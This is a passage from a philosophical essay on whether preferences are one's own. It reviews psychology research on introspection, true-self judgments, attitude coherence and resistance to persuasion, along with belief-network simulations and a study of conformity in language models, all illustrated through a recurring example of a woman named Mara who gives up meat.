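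In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. 12% chose the pair on the far left, and 40% chose the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain such choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them. A shopper cites the knit because people usually choose stockings for their knit. On this view, Mara's account of her own preference is about as accurate as a stranger's guess, and it is right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

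The stocking experiment is a somewhat unfair test of self-reports, because the four pairs were identical and nobody could have had a good reason for choosing one over another. Shoppers may also have looked at the pairs from left to right and settled on the last when none stood out. If so, "it seemed the best" fairly described what they were thinking, though it left out why they were looking at that pair when they decided.

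Social influence is easy to overlook in more ordinary decisions too. In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008) surveyed 810 Californians about saving energy. Respondents' beliefs about how much others conserved predicted their own conservation better than their other relevant beliefs did, yet they rated others' behaviour as their least important reason. The survey alone can't show they were wrong, because people who save energy may assume their neighbours do too. The gift-card observers similarly overestimated how many people shared their tastes.

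Nolan and colleagues dealt with that problem in a field experiment. They gave households different reasons to save energy, and told some only that their neighbours were doing so. They report that this message changed behaviour the most, although the people who received it rated it the least motivating. The message came before the change in behaviour, so its influence can't have been a projection of what people already did. This research uses "normative" more broadly than Deutsch and Gerard did, so a household may have taken its neighbours' habits as evidence that fans work well enough in August, without thinking about anybody's approval. Because the experiment compared groups, it doesn't show which households misjudged themselves, and some of those who said the message didn't influence them were probably right.

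People notice this kind of influence more readily in others than in themselves. Across five studies, *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep* (Pronin, Berger and Molouki, 2007) found that people saw others as more conforming than themselves, in matters from shopping to politics. *Do People Really Think They are Alone in a Crowd of Sheep?* (Plowman, 2020) points out that one of these studies had only 40 participants, all Princeton students. They rated themselves as much less likely to conform than the average Princeton student. If the 40 were typical and had judged accurately, the two ratings should have been about the same.

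Pronin and colleagues attribute the difference to an introspection illusion. People judge themselves by searching their thoughts for a wish to fit in, but they judge others more by their behaviour. Mara remembers reading about pigs and enjoying dhal. She doesn't remember deciding to copy anyone, so she concludes that she didn't. The visitor sees six people in one house eating lentils. The gap between their ratings doesn't show who is mistaken. Mara may be underestimating her housemates' influence, the visitor may be forgetting the Lebanese grocer downstairs, and quite possibly both are mistaken.

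### When people do know

Hurlburt's *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* (1990) describes the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon's long-running dispute with Nisbett and Wilson. Ericsson and Simon agreed that answers to "why did you do that?" are often guesses, but they thought people can report accurately on what they are attending to, especially if they think aloud as they work or report straight afterwards. Mara's account would be more reliable if someone had asked her to talk through her choices as she made them in the supermarket in April.

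The best recent evidence suggests that people know their own preferences better than many psychologists expected. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had Americans make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described in a table by nine features, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much each feature had counted. The researchers inferred the actual weights from the choices and measured how well the reported weights correlated with them. A correlation of 1 would mean that a person's reported weights matched the pattern of her actual ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

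The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. In a third study, where people chose between films and then had to watch a trailer, it was 0.57. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them hardly lowered the averages. When 147 decision scientists predicted the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

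The researchers tested whether people were just making plausible guesses, as Nisbett and Wilson would suspect, by showing each person's choices to an observer and paying the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers', so the choosers knew something that observers who had seen their choices didn't.

Their accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than anyone else. So if Mara assures the visitor that she knows her own mind, she gives him little reason to believe her account over a more hesitant person's.

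The conditions also made accurate reports easier, because participants saw the features in a table and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be worse at reporting social influences, because they would rather not know about them or admit to them. Their method could test this. A researcher could have Mara choose between a hundred pairs of dinners that differ in price, spiciness, whether they contain meat and how many of her housemates are having the same. If the last feature strongly affected her choices and she said that it hadn't, the researcher would have found an error in Mara's own report, which Nolan and colleagues couldn't do for any individual by comparing groups.

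Even a perfect score would not show that the participants knew where their preferences came from, because they reported how much they cared about kitchens and nobody asked where they had picked that up. Mara could know exactly how heavily animal suffering weighs in her choices without knowing about the cousin whom her patient housemate kept away from dinner. People seem to be fairly good at reporting what they want and why they choose it, at least when nothing embarrassing is at stake, but much worse at reporting how they came to want it. Christman's test requires knowing how a preference formed, since it depends on how a person would react to an adequate account of her history.

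### What observers approve of

Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, suggest that people can learn about themselves by watching their own behaviour and by seeing themselves through others' eyes. An old friend of Mara's knew her before she started eating lentils and has no need to think of her as independent, but the friend's own opinions about meat may bias their judgement.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people about a man whose behaviour had changed. In one scenario, he used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, or the reverse. People were more likely to say that the change reflected his "true self", the deepest and most essential part of him, when he had changed for the better. What counted as better depended on the observer's own moral views.

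In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of the three studies with 803 Americans. Participants rated how true to himself a person was being after a change, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 6.81 for good changes, 5.23 for bad ones and 5.74 for changes that were neither, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs. When participants had to attribute a change to either the true self or the "surface self", meaning what the person had learned from society or others, 65% chose the true self for a recovery from alcoholism and 35% chose it for a descent into alcoholism. But they chose the true self more often for a boss who got worse than for a boss who improved.

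The political results are more troubling for anyone who hopes to settle disagreements by asking around. Some of the changes moved towards liberal values, such as giving up the denial of global warming, and others towards conservative ones, such as becoming patriotic. Participants rated how far the person's true self had emerged:

| Who was judging | Change towards liberal values | Change towards conservative values |
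|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

This effect was much larger than in the original study. Lee and Feldman also asked about the surface self on a separate scale, where good and bad changes both scored about 47 out of 100. People saw more of the person in changes they approved of, but no less of society's influence. Changes that seemed to fit social norms even got slightly higher true-self ratings. Ordinary observers evidently don't treat coming from the person and coming from others as opposites, and Copp would say they are right.

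*Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, by De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, tested whether Americans believe the true self is good simply because they think well of human nature. Misanthropic Americans expected a reformed person to slip back into bad behaviour. Yet even the most misanthropic rated improvements as reflecting the true self more than deteriorations did, with average ratings of 5.92 and 4.10. The researchers then repeated the original study in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. People in the other three countries described themselves more in terms of their relationships and less as separate individuals than the Americans did. In all four countries, people were more likely to attribute good changes to the true self than bad or neutral ones, and by a similar margin.

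The pattern seems unlikely to be just a product of American optimism, but these samples don't establish that people everywhere think this way. The participants outside the United States came from universities, and 68 of the 170 Singaporeans failed an attention check.

Two observers can therefore know all the same facts about Mara's year and still disagree about her. A friend who loves steak will tend to say that her housemates have influenced her, and a vegan friend that she has finally become herself. Whether observers approve of a change may also affect which causes they pick out. A contributor to the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *'True self' Journal Club* describes studies, unpublished at the time, in which people explained why a young woman had ended a pregnancy. Those who thought abortion evil tended to mention that her boyfriend had recently left her, while those who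 thought it permissible tended to find the cause in the woman herself. In the same way, the friend who loves steak may remember the disapproving silences at dinner, while the vegan friend may remember the article about pigs.

### Whether philosophers can trust their cases

Philosophers test theories of autonomy against cases and rely on readers to agree about what the cases show. If readers' judgements are influenced by whether they approve of what a person wants, some of the cases may support a theory less than they seem to. Frankfurt's account gets much of its appeal from cases like that of Jane, the reluctant drug user. Most readers also think she should not take drugs, and this may influence their judgement that her desire for them is not her own.

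De Freitas and colleagues used two versions of a story about John, an assassin. In one, he decides after careful thought to quit, but the next day the money sways him and he kills again. People readily call this weakness of will. In the other, he decides after careful thought to go on killing, but the next day a feeling that it is wrong sways him and he looks for honest work. People are much less inclined to call that weakness of will. His considered judgement loses to his feelings both times, so a theory like Watson's, on which his judgements make up his point of view, should treat the two versions alike. De Freitas and colleagues think the responses differ because people place the good side of a conflict in the true self. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, offer the same explanation for similar differences in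 how people judge happiness, values and blame.

Historical accounts are also vulnerable to observers' feelings about a preference. Pettigrew described a sexist society that corrected only girls, and relied on the reaction that the girls' decency is still their own. If a reader is less sure that the boys' selfishness is their own, her fondness for decency may be influencing her reaction to the girls. Similarly, most readers are sorry that the self-starving woman is hungry, and they might look less hard for a flaw in her history if an unjust upbringing had made her harmlessly generous instead.

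A defender of intuitions could point out that the effect is a matter of degree. After bad changes, the average rating was still slightly above the middle of the scale, so people didn't refuse to see a person's true self in behaviour they disliked. The participants also answered a question about someone's deepest essence, which is different from the philosopher's question of whether Mara governs herself. Someone can think that gambling isn't the real Tom and still accept that Tom decided to gamble.

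Trained judgement may also be able to resist the effect. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics discusses Mark Pierpont, an evangelical Christian who was attracted to men and believed that acting on the attraction was wrong. Members of the public tended to say that his attraction revealed who he really was. Most philosophers have located the self in a person's values and commitments, which would imply that Pierpont's religious beliefs reflected his real self. Presumably many of them don't share his church's view of homosexuality, so they are following their theory even where it conflicts with their sympathies. But this helps only those who already trust the theory. If the theory was originally based on judgements about cases like Jane's, it may have the same bias as those judgements.

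A bolder reply is that observers should consider whether they approve of a preference when judging whether it is genuine. Some philosophers think that governing oneself includes being able to recognize good reasons. If so, when a man stops mistreating minorities, the most likely explanation is that he saw what was wrong with it, whereas a change for the worse suggests that something interfered with his judgement. Liberals and conservatives would then be reasoning in the same way from different views about which reasons are good. This makes the participants look more sensible, but it means that two people who disagree about meat would have to settle that dispute before they could agree on whether Mara's preference was her own. Many people ask whether a preference is someone's own because they can't agree on whether it is right.

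The most useful reply is to compare people who have the same preference, so that approval of it can't explain why they are judged differently. Ann and Beth are equally devoted to philosophy, so a reader who thinks only Ann's devotion is her own can't be reacting to what the two women value. The five Maras also share a preference. A vegan visitor may judge all of them too generously and a steak lover too harshly, but neither bias explains why the deceived Mara seems worse placed than the one who reasoned.

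Where no such pair is available, a philosopher can imagine the opposite preference formed in the same way and check whether the judgement stays the same. Enoch does something like this when he argues that even good preferences are not fully autonomous if someone instils them by unjust means. The visitor could imagine that Mara had been a vegetarian, had moved in with five meat-eaters, and after a year of good dinners and occasional disapproving silences had told him that she preferred steak.

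## Studies of whether coherent people are harder to influence

Coherence might protect Mara from the next influence, even though it can't show where her preference came from. Suppose she moves again, into a house of five people who barbecue every weekend. Her aversion to meat may last longer there if it fits her other values and beliefs than if she had never given it much thought. To test this, researchers have to measure how coherent people are before anyone tries to influence them, and then see who changes. If they measure coherence afterwards, they can't tell whether coherent people resisted or whether people became coherent by giving in.

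### Attitudes with support behind them

In 1995 the psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken reviewed research on how an attitude's structure affects its resistance to change. That structure includes a person's beliefs and feelings about the attitude's object, and the attitude's links to her other attitudes and values. Either part can make the attitude harder to change. Suppose Mara dislikes meat because she thinks it is cruel and expensive. If someone convinces her that it is cheap, she will still think it is cruel. If she also avoids meat because she values kindness, she can't give up her dislike without rethinking what kindness requires of her.

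The same year, Chaiken, Eva Pomerantz and Roger Giner-Sorolla discussed a measurable kind of structure, namely how well a person's overall evaluation of something matches her beliefs and feelings about it. Someone who says she strongly dislikes meat but lists mostly good things about it has low consistency. In a 1981 experiment, Chaiken and Mark Baldwin had measured how consistent students' attitudes to environmentalism were. The students later filled in questionnaires worded to remind some of them of things they had done for the environment and others of things they had done against it. Students with inconsistent attitudes then described themselves as more or less environmentalist depending on which questionnaire they got. The wording made little difference to students with consistent attitudes.

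This is good evidence that consistency predicts resistance, at least to a mild push. It is weaker evidence that consistency causes resistance, because nobody assigned the students their attitudes. The consistent ones may have known more about the environment or cared more about it, and either could explain why a questionnaire didn't sway them.

Researchers can test the cause more directly by changing how well supported people think their attitudes are. In the first experiment of *Values and attitude certainty* (2022), 190 students read an editorial against civil rights policies and wrote down their thoughts. A computer then gave each student a fake score for how much those thoughts were based on their important values. Some students got 9 out of 10 and others got 2, regardless of what they had written. On a nine-point scale of how clearly they knew their own attitude, students with the high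 score averaged 6.36 and those with the low score 5.57. The two groups' attitudes to the policies didn't differ reliably. In later experiments, people who gained clarity in this way also believed more strongly that they had resisted the message.

A made-up number was therefore enough to make people feel they knew their own minds. If the visitor asks Mara how strongly her diet is based on her values, her answer may reflect something she has heard about herself, such as a housemate's remark that she has always been soft-hearted.

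People can also form an attitude before they have the beliefs that support it. In *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes* (1994), Connie Kristiansen and Mark Zanna reviewed research on whether people use values to rationalize attitudes they already hold. The Mara who drifted into disliking mince might start mentioning animal suffering because visitors keep asking for a reason. After a few months of saying so, she may believe it, and linking her dislike to that reason could help her resist the influence of the barbecues. A psychologist who measured her attitudes before the move would find a well-supported preference, even though she disliked mince before she had the reason.

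### Clear selves and clear preferences

Some researchers measure the coherence of a person's whole self-image as self-concept clarity, the extent to which her beliefs about herself are clear, confident, consistent with one another and stable over time. *The Longitudinal Role of Self-Concept Clarity and Best Friend Delinquency* (Levey, Garandeau and colleagues, 2019) examined whether it protects teenagers from their friends' influence. The researchers followed 497 Dutch adolescents for six years from about the age of 13. Each year, the adolescents and their best friends reported which of 30 offences they had committed, from stealing at home to selling hard drugs.

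Among adolescents with low clarity, general delinquency correlated with their best friends' delinquency at 0.40. Among those with high clarity, the correlation was 0.25, and the difference was barely statistically significant. Levey and colleagues suggest that clarity may protect against peer influence.

But friends, like housemates, may already have been alike when they chose each other, so changes in delinquency are a better sign of influence than levels. If friends influence each other, an adolescent's delinquency should fall more slowly when a friend's does. The changes in adolescents and their friends were not reliably related in either group, and the estimates were higher for adolescents with a clear self-image (0.61 in the early years and 0.45 in the later ones) than for the others (0.22 and 0.20). These estimates are too uncertain to show that clarity makes people easier to influence,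 but they don't support the idea that it protects them. Fewer than three in ten adolescents named the same best friend every year, so what counted as a change in a friend's delinquency was often a difference between two friends. The researchers also grouped the adolescents by their clarity scores over all six years, so the study did not measure clarity before influence.

Self-concept clarity also has social causes. *The Developmental Trajectory and Influencing Factors of Self-Concept Clarity in Chinese Adolescents* found that teenagers' relationships with their parents fairly consistently predicted whether they gained or kept a clear self-image, while peer relationships mattered less. If clarity does protect teenagers from their friends' influence, some of that protection may come from their parents' influence.

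Other experiments have looked at how clear a particular preference is. In *When in Doubt, Follow the Crowd?* (2020), Venema, Kroese and colleagues used a "social proof" nudge, which steers a choice by showing what other people chose. In their first experiment, 255 people sorted colour patches, including seven that were hard to classify, into green and blue. One group saw a bar indicating that most earlier participants had called those seven green, another saw a bar indicating that most had called them blue, and a third saw no bar.

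Over the whole sample, the bars had no reliable effect, and only about half the people who saw a bar said they had noticed it. Among those who had, the green bar seemed to work, since they called the ambiguous patches green 74% of the time, compared with 57% for people without a bar. The blue bar should have lowered the figure below 57%, but people who noticed it called the patches green 63% of the time. Venema and colleagues suspect that the patches looked slightly green to begin with, so the bar worked only when it matched the way people already leaned. Noticing the bar also wasn't random, so people who noticed it may differ from those who didn't.

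The second experiment comes closer to Mara's case. The researchers asked 97 meat eaters how conflicted they felt about eating meat. The participants then selected or rejected products in an imaginary supermarket, first without bars and then with bars showing that 82% of earlier participants had rejected each meat product. The share of meat products they selected fell only from 30.7% to 28.1%, which could easily be chance. But the more conflicted people had said they were, the more their choices moved towards rejecting meat. So people whose preferences were less divided, as measured before they saw the bars, resisted the influence better. The evidence would be stronger if half the participants had seen the bars in the first round, because conflicted participants might have rejected more meat in the second round anyway.

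A conflicted shopper who follows the bar and leaves the sausages on the shelf may also be doing what part of her already wanted. She is easier to influence than a contented meat-eater, but it isn't obvious that she is less in charge of her choice.

### Values that have nothing underneath

Values may hold attitudes in place, but Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that people often have few reasons to support the values themselves. They argued that many values are truisms, beliefs that nearly everybody shares and hardly anybody questions. In their first experiment, people who analysed their reasons for particular values changed how they rated those values, which would be surprising if they had a stock of good reasons to draw on. In a second experiment, analysing reasons changed people's values only when the researchers hadn't given them supporting arguments.

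In the *Opinion Science* podcast episode *Values with Greg Maio*, Maio recalls noticing that people used values as "backstops for arguments" but could rarely justify the values themselves. They agreed that equality was important and could apply it to a dispute about discrimination, but struggled to explain why they cared about it. Such a value can be central to a coherent outlook and support many opinions even if the person has no reasons for holding it.

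The psychologist William McGuire had already studied how to protect beliefs like this, at a time when researchers mostly wanted to know how to make persuasion more effective, according to Fransen (2023), which repeats the first of his experiments. In 1961 McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis chose health beliefs that almost nobody disputed, such as the advice to brush one's teeth after every meal. People who had never heard these beliefs challenged gave them up surprisingly easily when they read an attack. Reading arguments for a belief beforehand helped only a little, while reading a few arguments against it together with their refutations helped much more. McGuire called this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine that contains a weakened form of a virus.

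Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, applied the method to equality. Some participants first prepared a defence of equality, either by supporting it or by refuting objections to it. A later message against equality persuaded them less than it persuaded people who had prepared nothing. Because the experimenters decided who would prepare a defence, this is better evidence that reasons cause resistance than the studies that only measured how consistent people were. Reasons can also affect whether people act on a value. In the first experiment in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (Maio, Olson and colleagues, 2001), people who had thought about their reasons for valuing equality later treated groups invented for the experiment more equally.

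When people hold a value without having reasons for it, every attitude that depends on that value is easier to change. HuffPost's *Creating Attitude Change by Influencing Values* describes a 2012 paper by Kevin Blankenship, Duane Wegener and Renee Murray, who tested whether opinions about a policy are easier to change by arguing about the policy or about the values behind it. They found that support for affirmative action fell more when a message attacked equality than when the same message attacked affirmative action. People argued back against the attack on affirmative action. The attack on equality made them less confident in equality, which weakened their support for affirmative action but didn't affect their views on policies unrelated to equality.

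The links that hold an attitude in place can therefore also change it when a linked belief changes. If one of Mara's new housemates tells her that refusing a burger is silly, she will probably argue back and win. Another could ask whether pain matters much to a creature with no idea of tomorrow, and never mention burgers. If Mara has no answer, her aversion to meat may weaken even though nobody attacked it. The Mara who drifted would still dislike the smell of mince after the same conversation, because her dislike doesn't depend on what she thinks about pain.

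### Wanting to be consistent

People differ in how coherent they are and also in how much they want to be. In 1995 Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom published a questionnaire that measures the desire to be coherent, which they called preference for consistency. They used it to study the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone makes a small request before a larger one. For example, a person who has agreed to sign a petition may then be more willing to volunteer an afternoon for the cause. The technique worked on people who scored high but not on those who scored low.

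The likely explanation is that people who want to be consistent treat what they have already agreed to as a reason for what they do next. If Mara cares about consistency and agrees to hold the tongs for five minutes one Saturday, she may find it hard to refuse when her housemates ask her to run the grill the next. In a later study, Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues found that reminding people with a low preference for consistency of their earlier help could even make them less likely to agree to the next request.

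This seems to conflict with the studies in which consistent people resisted influence, but the same motive could produce both results. Someone who wants to be consistent will resist an influence that clashes with an old commitment, but the same wish helps an influencer who has already got her to make a first commitment. The questionnaire also doesn't measure whether a person's attitudes actually fit together, since someone may want very much to be consistent because she has noticed that she isn't.

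### Belief networks in a crowd

*Collective Dynamics of Belief Evolution under Cognitive Coherence and Social Conformity* (Rodriguez, Bollen and Ahn, 2016) simulates people who care both about being coherent and about agreeing with their neighbours. Each person has the same set of concepts. A link of +1 between two concepts means the person thinks they go together, and −1 means she thinks they conflict. Three concepts and the three links between them form a triad, which is stable if the product of the links is +1 and unstable if it is −1.

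In Mara's case, the three concepts could be Mara herself, bacon and kindness to animals. Before she gave up meat, she liked bacon (+1), valued kindness (+1) and thought the two were compatible (+1), so the product was +1. If she comes to think that bacon conflicts with kindness, the third link changes to −1 and so does the product. She can make the triad stable again by ceasing to like bacon, ceasing to care about animals or returning to her old belief, and all three improve coherence equally.

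The model expresses this as an energy, which is low when things fit together:

internal energy = −(sum of the products of all triads) ÷ (number of triads)

It is −1 for a completely coherent person and +1 for a completely incoherent one. A second quantity, the social energy, falls as more of a person's links match those of her neighbours. The two add up to a total:

total energy = *J* × internal energy + *I* × social energy

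The number *J* is the strength of the drive for coherence, and *I* is the strength of peer influence. At each step, a randomly chosen person passes one of her links to a neighbour. If adopting the link would lower the neighbour's total energy, he accepts it. If it would raise the total by an amount Δ, he may still accept it, with this probability:

probability of accepting = *e*^(−Δ/*T*)

Here *T* is his susceptibility. The higher it is, the more readily he accepts a belief that doesn't fit.

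Suppose that *J* and *T* are both 2 and somebody tells Mara that bacon conflicts with kindness. Accepting this would raise her internal energy from −1 to +1, a rise of 2, which *J* doubles to 4 units. If nothing offsets this increase, she accepts with probability *e*^(−4/2), or 0.14. If agreeing with the people around her offsets 3 of the 4 units, 1 unit remains and the probability rises to *e*^(−1/2), or 0.61.

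With five housemates, and nobody in the network having more than five neighbours, an *I* of 4.5 gives exactly that offset when all five already believe the claim. The other rows follow from the same formula:

| Housemates who believe the claim | Remaining cost | Probability that Mara accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 0.06 |

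A single dissenter nearly halves the chance that she gives in. If her triad had started out unstable, flipping a link would have made it stable and lowered her total energy, so she would have accepted the new link every time, even if only one housemate believed it.

The protection is weaker when there are more concepts, because each link then belongs to a smaller share of the triads. Rodriguez and colleagues gave their simulated people five concepts, which form ten triads. Each link belongs to three of them, so flipping one in a coherent network raises the person's energy by only 1.2 units when *J* is 2. Without any social pressure, she would accept the new link 55% of the time. In this model, coherence protects people largely by making them return to their old links after they have changed them. Going back would lower her energy again, so she would do it as soon as somebody repeated the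 old link to her.

The researchers then simulated societies of 10,000 people. In one, everyone began with the same incoherent beliefs, and giving random beliefs to 1% of them was enough to break the consensus. The society later settled on a different, more coherent set. In another, everyone began with the same highly coherent beliefs, and the researchers added zealots, who try to convert others and never change their own minds. Converting the whole society took about half as many zealots when their beliefs were coherent as when they were incoherent, because converts to coherent beliefs were less likely to slip back.

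Coherence makes established beliefs hard to dislodge, but it also helps new beliefs take over. Someone who wants to change Mara's mind for good would do better to offer several ideas that support one another, whether or not they are true. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the truth may be more complicated and less coherent than a cult's dogma. In their simulations, a coherent cult could hold out against a less coherent mainstream even when its members often met outsiders. The zealots never changed their minds because the researchers had defined them that way. The simulation shows what follows if people weigh coherence against agreement by this rule, but other evidence is needed to show that they do.

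### Later models and a test on people

In the 2016 model, Mara either likes bacon or dislikes it. Aiyappa, Flammini and Ahn (2024), in *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks*, let links take any strength from −1 to +1, so people can change gradually. In a single triad, leaving out random noise and using the strengths the researchers chose for social influence (1.5) and coherence (1), the rule is:

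new link = old link + 1.5 × neighbour's link + product of the person's other two links

Results are capped at 1 and −1. Suppose all three of Mara's links are +1 and a neighbour sends −1 for one of them. That link falls to 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5. A second such message lowers it to 0, and a third makes it negative. If an old friend sends +1 before the third message, the link returns to 1. But if the link had been −1 while the other two were +1, a single message of +1 would have raised it to 1.

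On this account, coherence mostly delays change. A coherent Mara could visit the barbecue house for a weekend with little risk to her beliefs. If she lived there and heard the same thing every day from people who all agreed, she might change as fully as anyone, because she would be across town from the friends who could have reset her beliefs.

Hewson and Fang (2024), in *Evaluating internal and external dissonance of belief dynamics in social systems*, simulated people whose balance between coherence and agreement could shift. These simulated people gave more weight to their own beliefs when those were consistent, and more weight to their contacts when the contacts agreed with one another. Every simulation ended at an extreme. Either everybody ignored their contacts and became perfectly consistent, or everybody ignored their own inconsistencies and agreed with their contacts. Hewson and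 Fang think the model lacks a corrective that real people have, so the result may not apply to real people.

A drive for coherence can even create preferences. Seckin, Aiyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics*, divided simulated people at random into two groups. At first, each person firmly supported their own group and opposed the other, but had practically no opinion of lattes. People then met at random, picked up one another's beliefs and adjusted related beliefs to fit. In the run the researchers describe in detail, everyone came to associate lattes with Group A, and Group A's members came to like lattes while Group B's came to dislike them.

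Suppose Bob, who supports Group B, happens to see a Group A member with a latte. He links lattes with Group A, and because he opposes Group A, disliking lattes fits best with his other beliefs. But the dislike is accidental, much like the coherent but arbitrary prices that students gave after writing down their social security digits. The groups' tastes diverged only when social influence was fairly strong and people's drive for coherence was set above zero. A very strong drive reduced the divergence, because people made up their minds before they had learned who belonged to which group.

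Wolf and Schröder (2024), in *The critical role of emotional communication for motivated reasoning*, tested a related kind of network on 480 German drivers. The researchers first asked how much each driver cared about goals such as comfort and protecting the environment, how they felt about petrol and electric cars, and how well each kind of car served those goals. They used the answers to build a network for each driver and calculated how coherent it was. The drivers then read ten short statements for or against one kind of car.

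Drivers with coherent networks tended to agree or disagree strongly with a statement, though the pattern was less clear for disagreement. Those with less coherent networks tended to give answers in the middle. Coherence accounted for 2% to 23% of the variation in agreement, depending on the type of message. This fits the idea that coherent people welcome messages that suit them and reject the rest.

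But drivers with extreme attitudes also had the most coherent networks, so the study can't separate the effect of coherence from that of having a strong opinion. Agreeing with a statement also isn't the same as changing one's mind, so Wolf and Schröder asked drivers whether each statement had made their attitude more positive or more negative. People who like to think of themselves as firm may say "neither", though. When the researchers fitted their model to these answers, the simulated networks became more coherent after messages with emotional content, but not after purely factual ones. If real minds work the same way, persuasion can make a person more coherent, and a psychologist who tested her only afterwards might mistake that coherence for a sign of independence.

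### Resisting good reasons as well as bad ones

People can resist a message without having considered it properly. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, group the ways of resisting into four kinds: avoiding a message, contesting it or its source, processing it in a biased way, and bolstering the view one already holds. Their example of biased processing is a study of Bill Clinton's supporters during the Lewinsky affair. Strongly committed supporters began to give less weight to honesty in a politician and more to intelligence. They kept their opinion of Clinton, and it still fitted their views of what matters in a politician because they had changed those views.

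An experiment that records only whether people changed their opinions would count these supporters as resistant, along with anyone who had found a real flaw in the case against Clinton. Most of the studies that measured coherence first have this problem, because the experimenters tried to influence people with wording tricks, invented majorities or one-sided messages, and keeping an opinion despite these looks like good judgement. To find out whether coherent people judge better or just change their minds less, researchers would also have to give them good reasons to change and see whether they did.

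Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran this two-sided test on 23 language models by showing them the unanimous answers of supposed peers. They measured resistance, which is how often a model kept a correct answer when the peers were wrong, and receptivity, which is how often it gave up a wrong answer when the peers were right. Methods meant to make models stand firm generally raised resistance but lowered receptivity. On a test of general knowledge, the strongest published method raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Even an instruction to decide purely on the merits had this effect. The exception was asking a model to reason step by step before answering. In subjects such as mathematics, where the models could often work out the answer, this raised resistance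 by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It did not raise both where the answer depended on recall, or on a science test where the models' own reasoning was usually wrong.

People may not work in the same way, but the same logic applies to them. If Mara can check what she hears independently, for example by visiting a pig farm, she can reject the false claims and accept the true ones. Without such a check, a firmer attachment to what she already thinks will make her reject more true claims as well as more false ones.

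A person's existing views may include some that somebody else planted. *Opening the Mind to Close It* (Blankenship and Wegener, 2008) found that people who considered a message in light of values important to them thought about it more carefully, and that their resulting attitudes held up better against later attack. According to Blankenship's dissertation, *Opening the mind before it closes*, the extra thought occurred even when people didn't regard the new attitude as an expression of their core values. So a new attitude that came from somebody else's message can still be hard to change.

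Mara's patient housemate did something similar when he left out the article about pigs and remarked that she had always been soft-hearted. He could also have inoculated her by mentioning a few things pig farmers say and explaining what was wrong with each. At the barbecue house she would then hold out as well as the Mara who reasoned her way to the same view. But she would also hold out against the housemate's cousin if she met him, the one person who could tell her what she had missed. The same thing happens without a manipulator in the patients whose coherence Gough calls tyrannical, because their other attitudes protect the desire that most needs questioning. The neuroscientists gave Beth all of Ann's values, so she would now be exactly as hard as Ann to talk into taking up a hobby.
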